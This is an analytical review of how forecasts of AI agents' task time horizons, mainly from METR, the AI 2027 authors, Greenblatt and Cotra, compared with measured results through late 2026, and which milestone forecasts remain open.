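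Some of the forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group assessed its own accuracy in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised the group's estimate of how fast task horizons were doubling.

| Date | Forecast | Method | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
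| March 2025 | METR: doubling every 7 months, or about 7 hours by November 2026 | Line through models since 2019 | About 40 hours: too slow |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* graph: 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | Each doubling faster than the last | 0.66 times the forecast pace: too fast |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt: doubling every 170 days | Judgment, after measuring 135 days for 2025 | About 110 days: too slow |
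| Late 2025 | METR staff: 68% chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026, 29% for 32 hours | Average of 10 to 12 people's guesses | Astra appears to have passed both |
| January 2026 | Cotra: 24 hours at the end of 2026 (20th to 80th percentile 15 to 40) | Long-run trend, raised a little | About 40 hours by November: too low |
| Early 2026 | *METR Time Horizons*: tenfold yearly growth slows in 2026 or 2027 | Gains from reinforcement learning run out | No slowdown by November; 2027 still open |
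| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: about 8 to 9 hours | Other benchmarks and an online poll | 12 hours (5.3 to 66): low, but inside the interval |
| March 2026 | Cotra: over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Opus 4.6's result | On course for about 50: probably too high |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues: current doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months | TH1.1 and newer models | 3.6 months: inside the interval |

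### The curve in *AI 2027*

Like Kwa and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thought in March 2025 that the growth of horizons must eventually speed up. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth. Ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. The series of doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on) adds up to 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite at that point.

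The graph published with *AI 2027* was much easier to test. Its faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In August, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. In a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), β-redex took this as strong evidence against the curve, because the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months. β-redex was right about that curve, since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a 50% horizon only about twice GPT-5's on the same task set.

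Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, replied that the graph showed a simplified version of their model and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged an error in the graph. In its February 2026 grading, 80% horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published line but 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original model. The second score deserves less credit as a forecast because readers in April 2025 had only the graph, and the group picked the path from those that reached superhuman coding in March 2027.

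That path now looks wrong too. It reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at the end of 2026, while Astra's 80% horizon is probably only 7 to 10 hours. The gap is about four doublings, or more than a year at the current pace. Naam finds an even larger gap between the scenario and the companies' records of real work. A milder acceleration is still possible, and doubling times have shortened since 2023.

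### Forecasts of steady or slower growth

METR's seven-month doubling trend started from a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and its forecast for November 2026 was too low by a factor of five or six. METR's range for longer tasks has held up better. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes the trend as pointing to month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. A working month is about two doublings above the current 40 hours, so agents would reach that length in mid-2027 at the current pace.

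Greenblatt's often-quoted doubling time of 135 days was his measurement for 2025. He forecast a slower 170 days for the next two years or so, and thought a one-time jump with o3 might explain the faster figure. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on TH1.1, a doubling time of 170 days gives a horizon of 24 hours by 20 November 2026, and 135 days gives 40 hours. His measurement would have been a better forecast than the one he made. He also expected a two-week horizon (80 working hours) around the start of 2028. From the current horizon, agents would reach it in about May 2027 even at 170 days per doubling.

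Another commenter on tdo's thread expected a much sharper slowdown, predicting that models would fall behind even the older, slower trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Opus 4.6 entered that range well above the old trend.

*METR Time Horizons* allowed for a more gradual change, with growth slowing during 2026 and fully returning to seven-month doublings in 2027. The slow end of METR's November interval is 4.9 months, about two months short of that. But METR fitted that figure to models from a longer period, so it could hide a slowdown that began in the autumn. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* also pointed out that the 80% horizons, unlike the 50% horizons, seemed to return to their earlier slope after rising quickly up to o3, with Opus 4.6 close to the line. The forecast may therefore do better at 80% success than at 50%.

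The METR employees who answered the poll in late 2025 expected time horizons to grow faster than the long-run trend. The longest measured horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes, and their answers imply a median forecast of a little over 20 hours for the end of 2026, or a doubling every four and a half months. One reader objected that this forecast was far above trend, but it was still too low. The horizon passed 32 hours, which had a 29% chance according to the poll, and that is high enough that the result doesn't discredit the poll.

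Cotra's January median of 24 hours was slightly above the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20. By 5 March she considered it implausibly low, because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably, with ten months of the year left. At METR's latest growth rate, a 40-hour horizon in late November would reach about 52 hours by the end of December. That would make her January median about half the year-end figure and her March guess of over 100 hours about double it.

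### Estimating Opus 4.6 from other tests

Before METR published its result for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, one forecaster tried to estimate the model's time horizon from public benchmark scores. They added four tests to Epoch AI's combined index and converted the new scores into hours using a line fitted to eight models released after o3. In an informal poll, the forecaster's Twitter followers estimated 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

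The fitted line gave a much higher figure for Opus, mainly because of its score on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had chosen to publish benchmarks on which its model did well, and guessed 8.7 hours instead. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Refitting the index with those scores lowered the puzzles' estimated difficulty and put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus.

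METR measured a shorter horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex than for the older GPT-5.2, the opposite of the forecast order. The forecasting method was poor at ranking two new models, since one outside company's results were enough to reverse the order. It did better on the rough size of the horizon, but METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours was too wide to show much of an error.

### The recent slope against the long-run slope

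In January 2026 METR published three doubling times for TH1.1. Extending each of them for a year from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes gives a test on later data:

| Models used for the slope | Doubling time | Horizon implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 90 hours |

The middle slope comes closest to 40 hours, but that figure could be off by a factor of two, so the comparison can't firmly rule out the other two slopes. METR's new doubling time is better evidence against the long-run slope, because its interval includes only the two recent slopes. The recent trend therefore predicted better than the long-run one, but nobody can yet say how recent the data used to fit it should be. A trend fitted to a short window adjusts quickly when the pace changes, but one unusual model can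 distort it, as Cotra's revision in March probably shows.

Forecasters who assumed steady growth, or a mixture of the old and new rates, mostly guessed too low. One year of fast progress caused nearly all of these misses, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be. If growth had slowed in 2026, the same cautious methods would have seemed sound.

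Forecasts of task horizons for 2025 were too low, but some forecasts of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were too high. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to the 2025 survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected 88% by the end of the year, and the AI Futures Project gives the actual score as 81%.

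### Forecasts that are hard to settle

METR's employees gave only about a 60% chance that their poll question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and might not be able to report a comparable figure at the end of 2026. METR did extend the test, but the new horizons depend on different tasks and mostly on estimates of how long those tasks take people. Anyone scoring the poll therefore has to decide whether the new horizons are still the same measure.

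A nearly saturated test can't show whether some forecasts were right, even if its tasks stay the same. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon contains Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, so she could not tell from the measurement alone whether her January forecast was too high or too low. She relied instead on the long tasks the agent had solved. Forecasts of the doubling time are easier to score, since ErnestScribbler found that errors in human task times change the doubling time much less than they change the horizons.

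Time horizons may also become less informative when they are very long. Cotra points out that several people can divide a month-long project but can't usefully share the work of fixing one failing test. Most projects that take years are collections of shorter tasks. If agents could manage such a division well, an agent with an 80-hour horizon might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has instead proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it.

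Forecasts that use time horizons to date AI milestones have a further weakness, because the forecaster has to choose the horizon each milestone requires. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from his decision to cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were unsure that any finite horizon would mark the milestone, and they began to use revenue and programmers' reported speed-ups as well.

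### Price and efficiency

The main price and efficiency studies measure past rates and seldom predict a value for a given date, so there is less to check against results. Their rates can still be treated as forecasts for a rough check. Epoch AI's 2025 study found median price declines of 50-fold and 200-fold a year, far above the 13-fold average in its broader study of September 2026. Anyone who had extended the earlier medians would probably have expected prices to fall faster than they did, whereas forecasts of task horizons have usually underestimated progress. This is weak evidence, however, because the two studies used different tests and overlap in time.

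The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027 partly by adding up expected gains in compute and methods, so its forecast depended on efficiency. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade. These ratings don't isolate efficiency, because a company can reach a predicted ability by spending more than expected. Nathan Delisle's June 2025 audit, which the scorecard cites, is a better test of the essay's growth figures because it checked them one source at a time.

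A useful price forecast would include a task, a success rate, a price and a date. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2027 an agent will complete a particular 40-hour programming task in half of its attempts for under $500.

### Forecasts still open

If the trend found by Kinniment and colleagues continues, the 50% horizon will reach 200 hours in July 2027. The ends of METR's interval for the doubling time give a range from mid-April to early November of that year. The forecast would be wrong if the horizon reached 200 hours outside that range.

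METR may not be able to tell whether the forecast is right, because its longest tasks are also about 200 hours. On TH1.1, measurements became unreliable above 16 hours, roughly half the length of the longest task. If the same proportion holds for the new set, measurements will become unreliable above around 100 hours, a horizon agents would reach in April 2027. If METR could report only that the horizon in July was "over 100 hours", that would not show whether the forecast was right.

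The prediction of a slowdown will have failed if, at the end of 2027, models released that year still show horizons doubling every four or five months. Greenblatt also estimated in August 2025 that a one-month horizon at 80% success was four years away. If models reach it by 2027, that forecast will have been much too slow, and his forecast for 50% success was also too slow.

The AI Futures Project has made the boldest forecast. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

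METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. METR found that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which the group took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%. If METR is right, that forecast was badly off. But METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3 times, and it acknowledges that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations.

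The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. No company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to settle the question, so outsiders will need indirect evidence. If METR repeated its assessment in late 2027 and found AI still speeding up progress only about 1.7-fold, the forecast for 2027 would almost certainly have failed. If companies had agreed to a pause before then, the forecast's condition would no longer hold, and the result would not count for or against it.
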